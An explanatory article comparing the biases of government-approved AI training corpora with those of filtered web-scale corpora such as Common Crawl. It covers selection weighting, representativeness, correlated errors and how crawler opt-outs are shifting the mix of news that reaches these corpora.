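# Government-approved training data for AI models and how its biases compare with those of web-scale corpora

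## What is government-approved training data, and what is it compared with?

Government-approved training data is text that a public authority has selected or accepted for training AI language models, or that meets rules the authority has set. The usual alternative is text that software copies from the open web and filters. Several governments now screen developers' training data or supply their own collections. Some developers, without government involvement, use only text that is out of copyright or free to reuse. Each approach excludes some material, so comparing their biases requires identifying what is missing from each kind of collection and who decided to leave it out.

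A corpus is a collection of training text. A web-scale corpus holds billions of pages or more, drawn mainly from automated copies of the open web. A corpus is vetted if someone checked its sources or documents against stated rules before use. A vetted corpus is government-approved if a public authority set or accepted the rules or the contents.

### From text to answers

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

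If a sentence in a corpus ends with one claim nine times in ten and a rival claim once in ten, the model's average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the first claim. This penalty is smallest when p is exactly 0.9, whether or not the claim is true. Real models generalise across contexts and do not copy frequencies this neatly, but training pulls them towards the proportions of the text, and so towards its biases.

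Most leading developers keep their training recipes private. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a second round on 100 billion tokens of selected text rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. The second round used less than 2% as much data as the first, yet it improved the model on all the skills the team was targeting. A third, short round teaches the model to handle long documents. Building this base model took over 90% of the project's computing.

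Developers also do continued pretraining, in which they train a model that someone else has built on additional text, such as text in a language that the original corpus barely covered. This changes the model without erasing what it learned earlier, so a model later trained on approved text may still have gained most of its knowledge from the open web.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3, for example, was trained to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Post-training shapes a model's tone and format and which requests it refuses. A government can therefore influence answers through the pretraining corpus or through post-training, and if a finished chatbot unexpectedly avoids a topic, that alone is not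 enough to tell which one caused it.

Changing the proportions of text in a corpus changes what a model is good at, even when the model's design stays the same. GenLaw, a research group on generative AI and law, gives the example of a model trained on Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright e-books, which will be much worse on recent facts than one trained on Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect by training small models on their data in its natural proportions and on versions weighted towards question answering, mathematics or code. Each weighted version did best on its own target. On the mathematics tests, the prediction error was 0.719 bits per byte with the natural mix, 0.643 with the question-answering mix and 0.586 with the mathematics-heavy mix. These tests measured skill, not political or cultural slant. Few such choices are tested because, as GenLaw points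 out, retraining a large model for every decision costs too much.

### How the web becomes a corpus

Most public web-scale corpora are built from data collected by Common Crawl, an American nonprofit with about 18 staff. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google. Roughly once a month, it publishes a new copy of part of the web that anyone can download for free. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that that month's copy contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. Some of the largest companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, run their own crawlers.

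The Common Crawl archive contains much less than the whole internet, though people often describe it as a copy. The crawler gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when it takes fewer links to reach a site from the rest of the web. It obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and it truncates very large files. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer. Baack found that Common Crawl itself stresses that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

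Nobody trains a model on the archive as it stands, because too much of it is menus, spam, pornography, abuse or repetition. The Olmo 3 team began with 104 monthly crawls holding 252.6 billion documents and worked through these steps:

1. Software extracted the readable text from each page and dropped the formatting code.
2. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, about 1% of the pool.
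3. Simple rules removed pages that were too short or too long (40%), had too many symbols or too few letters (22%), or repeated themselves (13%), along with smaller groups of faulty pages.
4. A language identifier discarded pages that were not in English. With the rules, this left 38.7 billion documents.
5. Three passes of duplicate removal, for identical pages, near-identical pages and repeated passages, cut the pool to 9.7 billion.
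6. Classifiers, which are small programs trained to sort text, gave every document a topic and a quality score. Within each topic the team threw away the bottom 40% by quality and repeated the best documents up to seven times.

About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, or one in eighty of those at the start. Much of the loss is harmless, since the same page turns up in crawl after crawl. The last step instead selects for quality, using a classifier whose examples of good text were mostly conversations with chatbots and explanatory answers from a Reddit forum. It therefore favors text that resembles a helpful reply, which is reasonable for training an assistant but an odd way to judge a poem or a village newsletter.

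Other teams use different filtering rules and end up with different corpora. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, from twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies and blocked sites left 39.1 billion English documents. Their loosened rules kept 34.2 billion of these, compared with the 12.7 billion that conventional rules would have kept. Much of what the conventional rules discarded was technical writing, because a rule that counts letters classifies a page full of formulas as garbage. Li and colleagues also argue that the strict quality classifiers used in popular corpora narrow the range of subjects and reduce the amount of rare knowledge.

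Developers then add sources they have picked by hand. In the Olmo 3 mix, Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. So even the standard web-scale corpus is selected. But it includes web pages by default, unless a filter catches them, while a carefully vetted corpus includes only sources that have passed a check.

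### Publisher, builder, gatekeeper

Governments affect training data in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A government acts as a publisher when it releases laws, court rulings, statistics or parliamentary debates that anyone may read and, in many countries, reuse. Developers used such text long before chatbots. GenLaw's history of the field includes Europarl, a set of European Parliament transcripts in several languages that researchers used to build translation systems, and the One Billion Word Benchmark of 2013, drawn from government documents and news. Developers began copying the web on a large scale later in the 2010s, when larger collections produced better models and people could not select text by hand fast enough. A government acting as a publisher can still bias a model, because officials write in their own interest and may produce a great deal of text, but it does not control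 what else the developer uses.

A government acts as a builder when it assembles or pays for a corpus. The result is usually a national corpus, meant to cover a country's language and culture better than the open web does. Taiwan's digital ministry, for example, offers one to developers. Officials or their contractors choose what to collect, but their choices affect only the models whose developers use the corpus, and those developers can add any other data.

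Of the roles a state can have, only the gatekeeper decides what data may be used. China acts as a gatekeeper through its rules for public chatbots, which require developers to screen their sources. A state can also have several roles at once. Russia's 2026 AI law opens state data to developers, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). The law also offers developers state support on condition that they respect what the statute calls traditional Russian values, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets's *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026).

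The difference affects whether a bias can be attributed to the developer. If a model trained on parliamentary debates reproduces the language of those debates, the cause is the developer's choice of source. But a model may also lack information about a banned newspaper because the law kept the paper out of every corpus, in which case no developer in that country could have included it.

### The range of vetting

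| Kind of corpus | Who decides what goes in | What else the developer may use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | The developer, mostly by automatic rules | Anything lawful | The web part of Olmo 3's data |
| Openly licensed and public-domain text | The developer, by legal status | Nothing, by its own choice | The Common Pile |
| Optional national corpus | A government or its contractors | Anything lawful | Taiwan's corpus |
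| Screened sources | The developer, applying the state's tests | Only what passes | China's rules |
| Closed list | The state, source by source | Nothing | The far end of the range |

Most real cases lie in the middle rows, and a single model can combine several of them. A corpus can also be vetted without state approval. For example, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built the Common Pile from text that is free to reuse or out of copyright, following stated rules about licences. An authority can also approve a corpus after testing only a small sample, so approval doesn't guarantee that the whole corpus was vetted.

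Labels on a corpus can also be misleading. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that many people think Dolma, the Allen Institute's series of corpora, is openly licensed because the collection carries an open licence. That licence covers how the documents are arranged and gives no rights over the documents themselves.

### The case for vetted text only, and the case against

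Supporters of vetting can argue that someone always selects the training data, as the pipeline above shows. At present, engineers at a few firms select it using blocklists and classifiers, and Baack and colleagues observe that little is known about the datasets behind the most popular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Vetting would replace this process, which outsiders cannot inspect, with selection under published rules.

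The first benefit would be knowing where each document came from. Finding a text on a website does not show who wrote it or whether the site had the right to post it. GenLaw's examples include the emails of Sony executives, which hackers stole and put online, and private chats that leaked during a harassment campaign. A developer who knows a document's origin can credit its author, honour a request for removal or correct an error at the source.

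A corpus that admits only vetted sources should also take in fewer illegal and harmful documents. Automatic filters miss some of these, and even reputable sites contain unsuitable material. The Olmo 3 team gathered PDFs with a focus on academic sites and still had to remove 4.9% of them, about eight million documents, to keep out sensitive personal information.

Curated collections and web-scale corpora also differ in accountability. Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes a search assistant that recommended putting glue on pizza. A journalist traced the advice to a Reddit comment more than a decade old. Nobody had chosen that comment as a source on cooking, so nobody had to defend it. Readers who find a gap in a library's collection, by contrast, know whom to complain to. Washington advises developers to "imitate a library"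 by building a structured, documented collection that exists to serve its users.

None of this requires a government. The case for state approval rests on two further claims, that only a public authority can compel firms to disclose their sources and hold them all to one standard, and that voters in a democracy can dismiss the people who set that standard.

Opponents object to that single standard because every selector leaves things out, through ignorance as well as design. If five developers each have a one-in-five chance of omitting a topic and choose independently, the chance that all five omit it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, and someone who gets a poor answer from one model can try another. If one gatekeeper with the same error rate chooses for all five, the chance is one in five, and users can't discover the gap by switching models. The gap is also hard to notice because, as Washington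 notes, a model that lacks good sources on a subject tends to answer anyway by making arbitrary associations.

A government also has a stake in what it approves, because it would be judging text about its own wars, elections and minorities. The documents it has most reason to exclude are the ones outsiders would most want a model to be trained on. Even a government acting in good faith would have to rely on curators, who can be a narrow group. Washington, who favours curation, concedes this and gives the example of Wikipedia, where early editors, disproportionately men from Western cultures, still have the most influence. Excluding a text can backfire even when everyone agrees that it is vile. GenLaw reports that some researchers would rather leave in some toxic material so that a model can recognise it.

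The five independent developers are an idealisation. Baack describes how model builders reuse a handful of filtered versions of Common Crawl, partly to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, so their omissions overlap too. How much a gatekeeper would add to that overlap is an empirical question. The legal position is clearer. Li and colleagues thought the usual filters discarded too much, so they wrote new ones. Under a closed list, a developer with the same complaint would have to persuade the state.

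## What would make a corpus representative, and which gaps can be corrected?

A corpus can be representative only of something, such as a country's speakers or its published books, and people who use the word often don't say of what. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on this ambiguity, including *Representative Sampling, III* (1979). *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarises the six uses that Kruskal and Mosteller found. Writers may call a sample representative just to praise it, without evidence. They may also mean that nothing skewed the selection, that the sample has every group in the same proportion as the population, that it consists of typical or ideal cases, or that it includes every kind of case. Sixth, they may use the word as a placeholder for a sampling method they describe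 later.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also checked 108 papers that introduced new datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Sixty-six of them appealed to the inclusion of every kind of case and 15 to the idea of a miniature, while ten simply asserted that their data were representative. (A paper could do more than one of these.)

A corpus often can't both be a miniature of a population and cover the full range of cases. In a miniature, a language spoken by 1% of a country gets 1% of the text. A corpus built for coverage has to contain that language, and may need much more than 1% for a model to learn it at all. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard liken coverage to Noah's Ark, which took in every species regardless of its numbers. They trace one use of the idea to Harry Roberts, who proposed in 1971 that committees be chosen for coverage to guard against the biases of the people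 who appoint them.

### Representative of what?

Take an invented case, a large dam that a government plans to build. A corpus of text about the dam could aim at any of five targets:

| Target | What the shares should match | Effect in the case of the dam |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | What people in the country say and write | Villagers who would lose their homes count as much as columnists |
| All published text | Everything in print or online | Ministries, contractors and newspapers dominate, because they publish most |
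| The model's users | The people who will ask the questions | City students may outweigh farmers |
| Expert opinion | The judgement of specialists | A few hundred engineers and ecologists outweigh everyone else |
| Range of political views | Every position that a party or movement holds | A small party's objections get room of their own |

In a 1992 paper, the linguists Sue Atkins, Jeremy Clear and Nicholas Ostler distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive. A tabloid written by a few dozen people and read by millions is a large part of what a country reads but a tiny part of what it writes. Private conversation would deserve a large place by either measure, but hardly any of it is available to collect. The textbook unit *Corpus representativeness and balance* reprints part of that paper, along with Douglas Biber's argument that nobody can judge a corpus unless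 its builders defined what it should represent, because there is otherwise nothing to compare it with. *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (Egbert, Biber and colleagues, 2022) ties representativeness to a particular research goal, so a corpus may suit one question but not another.

Expert opinion is a reasonable target for some subjects, but it can also fail. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe the history of American crop reporting. From 1862 a farming magazine, and soon the new Department of Agriculture, collected harvest estimates from local volunteers chosen for their good judgement. They were useful because they were unlike other farmers. By the 1920s the estimates were going wrong, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and officials began asking farmers only about their own farms. The reporters'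 differences from other farmers then became a defect, which random sampling eventually solved.

No corpus can match a population in every respect. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, and a sample that matches the population on each trait separately may still get the combinations wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which traits count, and their ideals can shape the choice unnoticed. Chasalow and Levy's example is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which many readers took as a portrait of America. The study's researchers wanted a town as representative as possible of American life, but they chose one with an unusually small immigrant and Black population and then left Black residents out of their results. A commission that assembles text to represent a nation could make the same mistake in good faith.

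The web is not a neutral standard either. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, concluded that the web represents only itself, and that other corpora don't represent anything beyond themselves in any well-understood sense either. So a critic who shows that a government's corpus differs from the web must still argue that the web was closer to a target worth having.

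### How selection changes the shares

Once someone has named a target, a short piece of algebra describes what selection does to it. Let x be a kind of document, such as a newspaper article that criticises the dam. Its share of the target is p(x). The chance that a document of this kind gets into the corpus is s(x). Its share of the finished corpus, q(x), is then

q(x) = p(x)s(x) / S,

where S is the average chance of inclusion across the whole target. If s(x) is the same for every kind of document, it cancels and the corpus has the same proportions as the target, apart from chance variation. Selection biases the shares when s(x) differs between kinds.

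Before a document enters a corpus, someone must put it online, a crawler must reach it, a filter must keep it and, in some countries, the authorities must permit it. Its overall chance of inclusion, s(x), is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. If the chance is one half at each of four stages, one document in sixteen gets through. If the chance at any stage is zero, s(x) is zero.

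Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, set out the usual correction, which gives each document the weight

w(x) = S / s(x).

S is a constant, so only 1/s(x) matters. In training, the weight multiplies the penalty for predicting a document badly. Documents of a kind that rarely enters the corpus get high weights because, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains, they have to account for similar cases that nobody selected. Cortes and colleagues prove that with exact weights the expected penalty equals the penalty on the target, provided s(x) is above zero for everything in the target. The training penalty is a sum over the documents in the corpus, so an absent document has no term for a weight to multiply.

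### The dam in numbers

Suppose people have written 100,000 documents about the dam, 70% supporting it and 30% criticising it, and a representative corpus would match these proportions. A web corpus includes half of the supportive documents and a tenth of the critical ones. A government-approved corpus includes all of the supportive documents and none of the critical ones.

| Collection | Approving | Critical | Critical share |
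|---|---|---|---|
| Everything written | 70,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| Web corpus | 35,000 | 3,000 | 7.9% |
| Web corpus, critical documents weighted by 5 | 35,000 | 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 | 30% |
| Approved corpus | 70,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Approved corpus, critical documents weighted by 5 | 70,000 | 0 × 5 = 0 | 0% |

The formula divides the average chance of inclusion, 0.38, by each document's own chance. An approving document gets 0.38/0.5 = 0.76 and a critical one gets 0.38/0.1 = 3.8, so the critical document's weight is 5 relative to the approving one.

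The correction costs precision, because 3,000 documents now do the work of 15,000. Leslie Kish, an American survey statistician, devised the standard measure of this loss, which *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, writes out. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted documents that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = (35,000 × 1 + 3,000 × 5)² / (35,000 × 1² + 3,000 × 5²) = 50,000² / 110,000 ≈ 22,700.

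The 38,000 documents therefore have an effective sample size of about 22,700. Kish's formula concerns the precision of an average, so for a language model it is only a rough guide to how much variety has been lost.

Leaving the web corpus uncorrected would be much worse. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) shows that a biased sample gains little from being large. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, whom the pollster Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of home addresses, tracked the official figure well. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April a random sample of fewer than ten people would have had the same typical error as the Facebook survey.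 The same calculation for the dam divides the variance of a single random document, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, by the squared error, (0.30 − 0.079)² ≈ 0.049, which gives about 4. The 38,000 web documents are therefore no better a guide to how much criticism exists than four documents drawn at random.

The right weight also depends on the target. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measure coverage by entropy, which is highest when every category has an equal share. A developer who followed that measure would aim for 50% criticism instead of 30%, which would raise the weight on critical documents to 11.7 and reduce the effective sample to about 11,000. Neither target is wrong, but a developer who never states a target can call either result balanced.

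The approved corpus is unrepresentative whichever target population is chosen. According to *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018), the severity of the gap depends on the proportion of the population that is missing and how much it differs from the rest. Here 30% is missing and it differs completely. The same paper notes that correcting such a gap requires another source of information about the missing part. For a corpus, that means getting the critical documents from somewhere else. A developer can do this, even after pretraining, unless they are allowed to use only approved text.

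### Limits of the correction

In practice, a weight of 5 can mean training the model on each critical document five times. Developers already repeat text they value, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best web pages. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, for a fixed amount of computing, about four passes over a dataset work as well as new data, but further passes help less. In experiments at Apple, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that developers could reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times if they mixed it into plenty of other text. A weight of 5 is therefore feasible for one topic. It is less clear that a developer could correct thousands of topics this way. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, cites earlier experiments in which performance could fall significantly once repeated text exceeded 3% of the corpus.

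Larger weights lead to memorisation. Suppose the web corpus had picked up only 30 of the 30,000 critical documents. Restoring their 30% share would take a weight of 500, and the effective sample would fall to about 330. A 2025 survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, reports that models seldom memorise text that appears only a few times, but memorisation grows faster than the number of copies. Larger models also need fewer repetitions, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). A model that had seen 30 documents 500 times each could probably recite them, but would know little of what was in the other 29,970. At that point under-weighting is nearly as bad as omission, even though s(x) is above zero. Statisticians often shrink extreme weights for a related reason. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that errors can become excessively large when selection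 was very uneven. Shrinking the weights leaves some of the bias in place.

The correction also assumes that the critical documents in the corpus resemble the ones left out. If filters kept engineers' reports and dropped angry posts by villagers, a weight of 5 would restore the right amount of criticism, but it would all be from engineers. Bradley and colleagues found a similar error in the Household Pulse, a survey by the US Census Bureau. In March 2021, only 14% of its respondents were in the lowest education group, compared with 39% of adults. Weighting raised that share to 39%, but by May the survey was still overestimating vaccination by 14 percentage points. The people who answered evidently differed from those who didn't in ways that education, age, sex and race did not capture.

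A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows s(x) for the web. Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in each of its crawls, so a researcher can draw a proper random sample of the archive, but no such list exists for the pages the crawler never reached. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes that no other public collection would allow the calculation either. A developer also can't work out the chances from the crawler's rules, because the link score that guides the crawler is correlated with language, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). An apparent preference for well-connected sites is therefore partly a preference for certain languages. For some text the chance may be zero on the web too. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) counted 160 languages in Common Crawl and found that whole classes of small languages were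 absent.

A vetted corpus can have gaps that are easier to identify. The builders of the LOB corpus, a collection of British English compiled in the 1970s, drew their texts at random from published lists of 1961 books and periodicals, so anyone can work out what had a chance of being included. A government that published its rules and its rejected sources would likewise make s(x) known, including where it is zero. Outsiders could then list the gaps precisely, which they can't do for the web, though the list would not supply the missing text. Official data can also be incomplete. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) treats Uruguay's 2023 census, an attempt to count everyone, as a sample with unknown selection because it missed some groups more than others, and warns that a model trained to recognise who was counted may reproduce the gaps it is supposed to fill. A classifier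 trained on an existing corpus to recognise good text could likewise reproduce that corpus's gaps.

The algebra is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each kind of document as separate and language models generalise. A model trained on text about dams in other countries can guess many of the objections to this one, and text that is missing in one language may be present in another. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) reports a comparable result from simulated surveys in which part of the population could never be reached, like people without internet access in an online poll. Excluding people completely mattered mainly when the quantity of interest did not follow a straight line. Extrapolation can work when the missing part continues the pattern of the rest. But *On valid descriptive inference from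 non-probability sample* (2018) points out that, where units have no chance of inclusion, this assumption rests on belief alone because the data cannot be used to test it.

The assumption is especially weak for political exclusions, since censors remove documents because they differ from what remains. A model may reconstruct the general case against dams, but it cannot infer the name of a flooded village or the contents of a suppressed safety report.

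### Independent and shared errors

A common defence of web-scale corpora is that their many authors' errors cancel, and sometimes they do. If one newspaper overstates the cost of the dam and another understates it, a model trained on both may end up near the truth. If each source's estimate of some figure is typically off by 10 points, in either direction, and the errors are independent, the average of K sources is typically off by 10/√K points, or 1 point for a hundred sources.

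Independence does most of the work in that sum. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the typical error of the average is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.3, a hundred sources reduce the error only to about 5.5 points, and ten thousand do little better. Adding sources does not shrink the error they share, so even a very large number are together only about as accurate as three independent sources.

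A single gatekeeper can push ρ towards 1 on the subjects it controls. If every approved outlet must avoid the same topic or report a ministry's figure, adding more outlets only repeats the same error. State-coordinated media, in which a government scripts or selects the news that many outlets print, have this effect even though they look like many separate sources. Approved newspapers may still disagree freely on subjects the gatekeeper doesn't control, such as football or the weather, and there their errors can cancel out as well as those of other sources.

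Web sources are often far from independent. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette pointed out in 2003 that newspapers adapt and republish the same Reuters reports, and asked whether each reprint counts as a new piece of writing. Reprints don't help errors cancel out, because they repeat the original's mistakes. Developers remove duplicates, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-copies, paraphrased templates and pages with the same content still get through. Authors also restate one another's claims in their own words, which no duplicate filter is designed to catch.

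Removing copies can lower ρ, as can seeking out sources with different owners, languages and politics. A public authority could require both, but it would have to admit sources that disagree with it. A corpus drawn only from outlets that share its view would keep their shared error, however large the corpus became.

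## How do web-scale corpora distribute their biases?

Many people shape a web-scale corpus. Individuals decide whether to publish, site owners and hosting companies decide which crawlers to admit, and developers decide what to filter out afterwards. These choices all favour some text over other text, often in conflicting ways. The resulting bias is harder to trace to anyone than bias introduced by a ministry, though researchers have measured a good deal of it.

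### Who writes, and in which language

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), makes the best-known argument that a huge corpus can still be narrow. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in richer countries write more of what is online. Early training sets narrowed the range of writers further. OpenAI chose the pages for GPT-2, its 2019 model, by following links that Reddit users had posted, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, between 9% and 15% were women. Harassment also drives some people off the large platforms, and the blogs they set up instead have few incoming links. Crawlers are less likely to find those blogs, so collecting more pages the same way mostly adds more text by the same people.

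This argument is about proportions. A larger crawl picks up more rare text in absolute terms, so it can improve coverage while leaving the proportions as lopsided as before. Most open corpora now start from Common Crawl instead of Reddit's links. Reddit still has some influence, because the classifier that scored pages for Olmo 3 was trained partly on answers from a Reddit forum.

Language is the easiest imbalance to measure within Common Crawl. In 2026, English is the main language of about 42% of its pages and Chinese of about 4%, while most languages have almost none. Using Common Crawl's figures for August 2026, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because Keenable found speaker estimates for only seven of the 122.

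It is unclear whether these shares misrepresent the web, because estimates of the web's own language mix differ widely. *WWW state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at 20.08% of all web pages and Chinese at 19.04%. If those figures are right, English's 42% share of Common Crawl is about 2.1 times its share of the web, while Chinese's 4% is about 0.21 times its share, so an English page is about ten times as likely as a Chinese one to be in the archive. But W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English 49.5% of websites in August 2026, which would make English slightly under-represented in Common Crawl. W3Techs counts websites rather than pages, and OBDILCI's figures for the whole web are partly estimates built on other estimates.

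Part of the gap may arise because crawlers guided by links tend to miss sites that few others link to. OBDILCI also reports that Chinese accounts for only 2.77% of pages on the million most visited sites, close to its share of Common Crawl. This suggests that much of the Chinese text OBDILCI counts is on sites that rank low internationally and attract few links from elsewhere.

Common Crawl has begun to treat its archive's unrepresentativeness as a problem to fix. In the *Q2 2026 Update*, its director Rich Skrenta writes that the dataset should represent the open web's languages, communities and cultures, and reports work on languages that large web datasets often overlook. Two years earlier, Common Crawl staff told Baack that the archive was not a representative sample of the web.

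### Sites that refuse crawlers or charge readers

Site owners who do not want AI companies to use their text can ask crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot to stay out by naming them in the site's robots.txt file. Few did so before OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by a research group called the Data Provenance Initiative, traced how sites' restrictions changed after that. It examined old versions of the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 sites that had supplied text to three well-known corpora (Google's C4, RefinedWeb from Abu Dhabi and the Allen Institute's Dolma). The sample combined the largest suppliers with 10,000 sites drawn at random.

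In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these corpora came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024, 5–7% did. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. A larger share of the corpora, around half of all the text, came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or AI use, but most crawlers ignore terms written in ordinary prose.

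The largest sites differ from the rest of the web in more than their size, as Longpre and colleagues' hand-labelled samples show:

| Feature of the site | 2,000 largest suppliers | Random sites | Share of text in the three corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| News or periodical | 50.0% | 5.3% | 11.5–22.9% |
| Organisation's or personal site | 12.7% | 71.2% | 46.3–57.3% |
| Blog | 3.9% | 15.1% | 16.3–23.2% |
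| Social media or forum | 11.8% | 1.6% | 5.1–14.9% |
| Academic | 9.8% | 3.8% | 2.6–3.1% |
| Government | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.8–0.9% |
| Has a paywall | 24.6% | 1.6% | 4.1–10.8% |
| Bars AI crawlers | 26.5% | 3.4% | 5.0–6.6% |

Some of the estimates in the last column have wide margins of error, and a site can belong to more than one type. Still, the pattern is clear enough. Paywalls and opt-outs cluster on the same large, professionally edited sites, so a crawler that respects them loses news and forums first and keeps company websites and shops. (Government sites supply less than 1% of the text, so a corpus made mostly of official documents would be a drastic change of diet.)

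Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it barred any one of the crawlers they tracked, so their counts can overstate how much text is closed to a particular crawler. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 4.1% for Meta's. Sites often don't block small developers' crawlers because they don't know about them. Two companies that both obey robots.txt can therefore end up with different corpora.

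An opt-out stops future visits but doesn't remove the copies Common Crawl has already made. If a newspaper barred CCBot in 2024, its earlier reporting is still in the archive, so a model trained on every crawl may learn how the paper covered the 2016 American election but not how it covered the one in 2024. Longpre and colleagues therefore expect opt-outs to make corpora older as well as less varied. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, went further. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes checking each site's current robots.txt and, where a site has opted out, removing its pages from all the web data back to 2013. This respects the owner's latest wishes but also removes the older reporting.

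#### Which news sites leave

Reputable news sites opt out of AI crawling more often than misinformation sites do, so opt-outs leave a corpus with news that is less reliable overall, as well as less of it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets by hand. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

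Common Crawl collects pages with a crawler called CCBot. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If each site used to supply the same number of new pages, CCBot complies with the opt-outs, and nothing else has changed, the reputable sites now supply 51.7% as many new pages as before and the misinformation sites 96.9% as many. Under these assumptions, opt-outs have cut the weight of reputable news relative to misinformation in new crawls to about 53% of its previous level.

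The real gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites is probably smaller than the gap in their robots.txt rules. Sites can also refuse a crawler that gives its name, even if their robots.txt doesn't block it. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. They didn't run this test for CCBot. The study's reliability ratings also cover mainly English-language outlets and depend on one organisation's judgement.

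The shift in quality comes with a political shift. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, followed 8,082 news sites from 2022 to 2025, using ratings from the same organisation. Outlets rated high or very high for factual reporting make up 54.5% of the sample but 85–97% of the bans, depending on the AI company. Outlets near the political centre or moderately left of it make up 52% of the sample but 75–92% of the bans. As outlets imposed bans, the news still open to ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity became less factual and moved to the right, with each site weighted by its 2022 search traffic. For Google's Gemini, factuality and political leaning stayed roughly the same.

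Zhou and colleagues counted crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question and left out those that gather training data. Publishers may well treat the two differently, so the result is only indirect evidence about corpora. They also found that AI services sent readers to sites that were more factual on average than those reached through ordinary search, even though the pool of available sites had worsened. A service can therefore partly compensate for a worse pool by selecting well from it. A developer could do the same when filtering a corpus, provided the filter can recognise reliable news.

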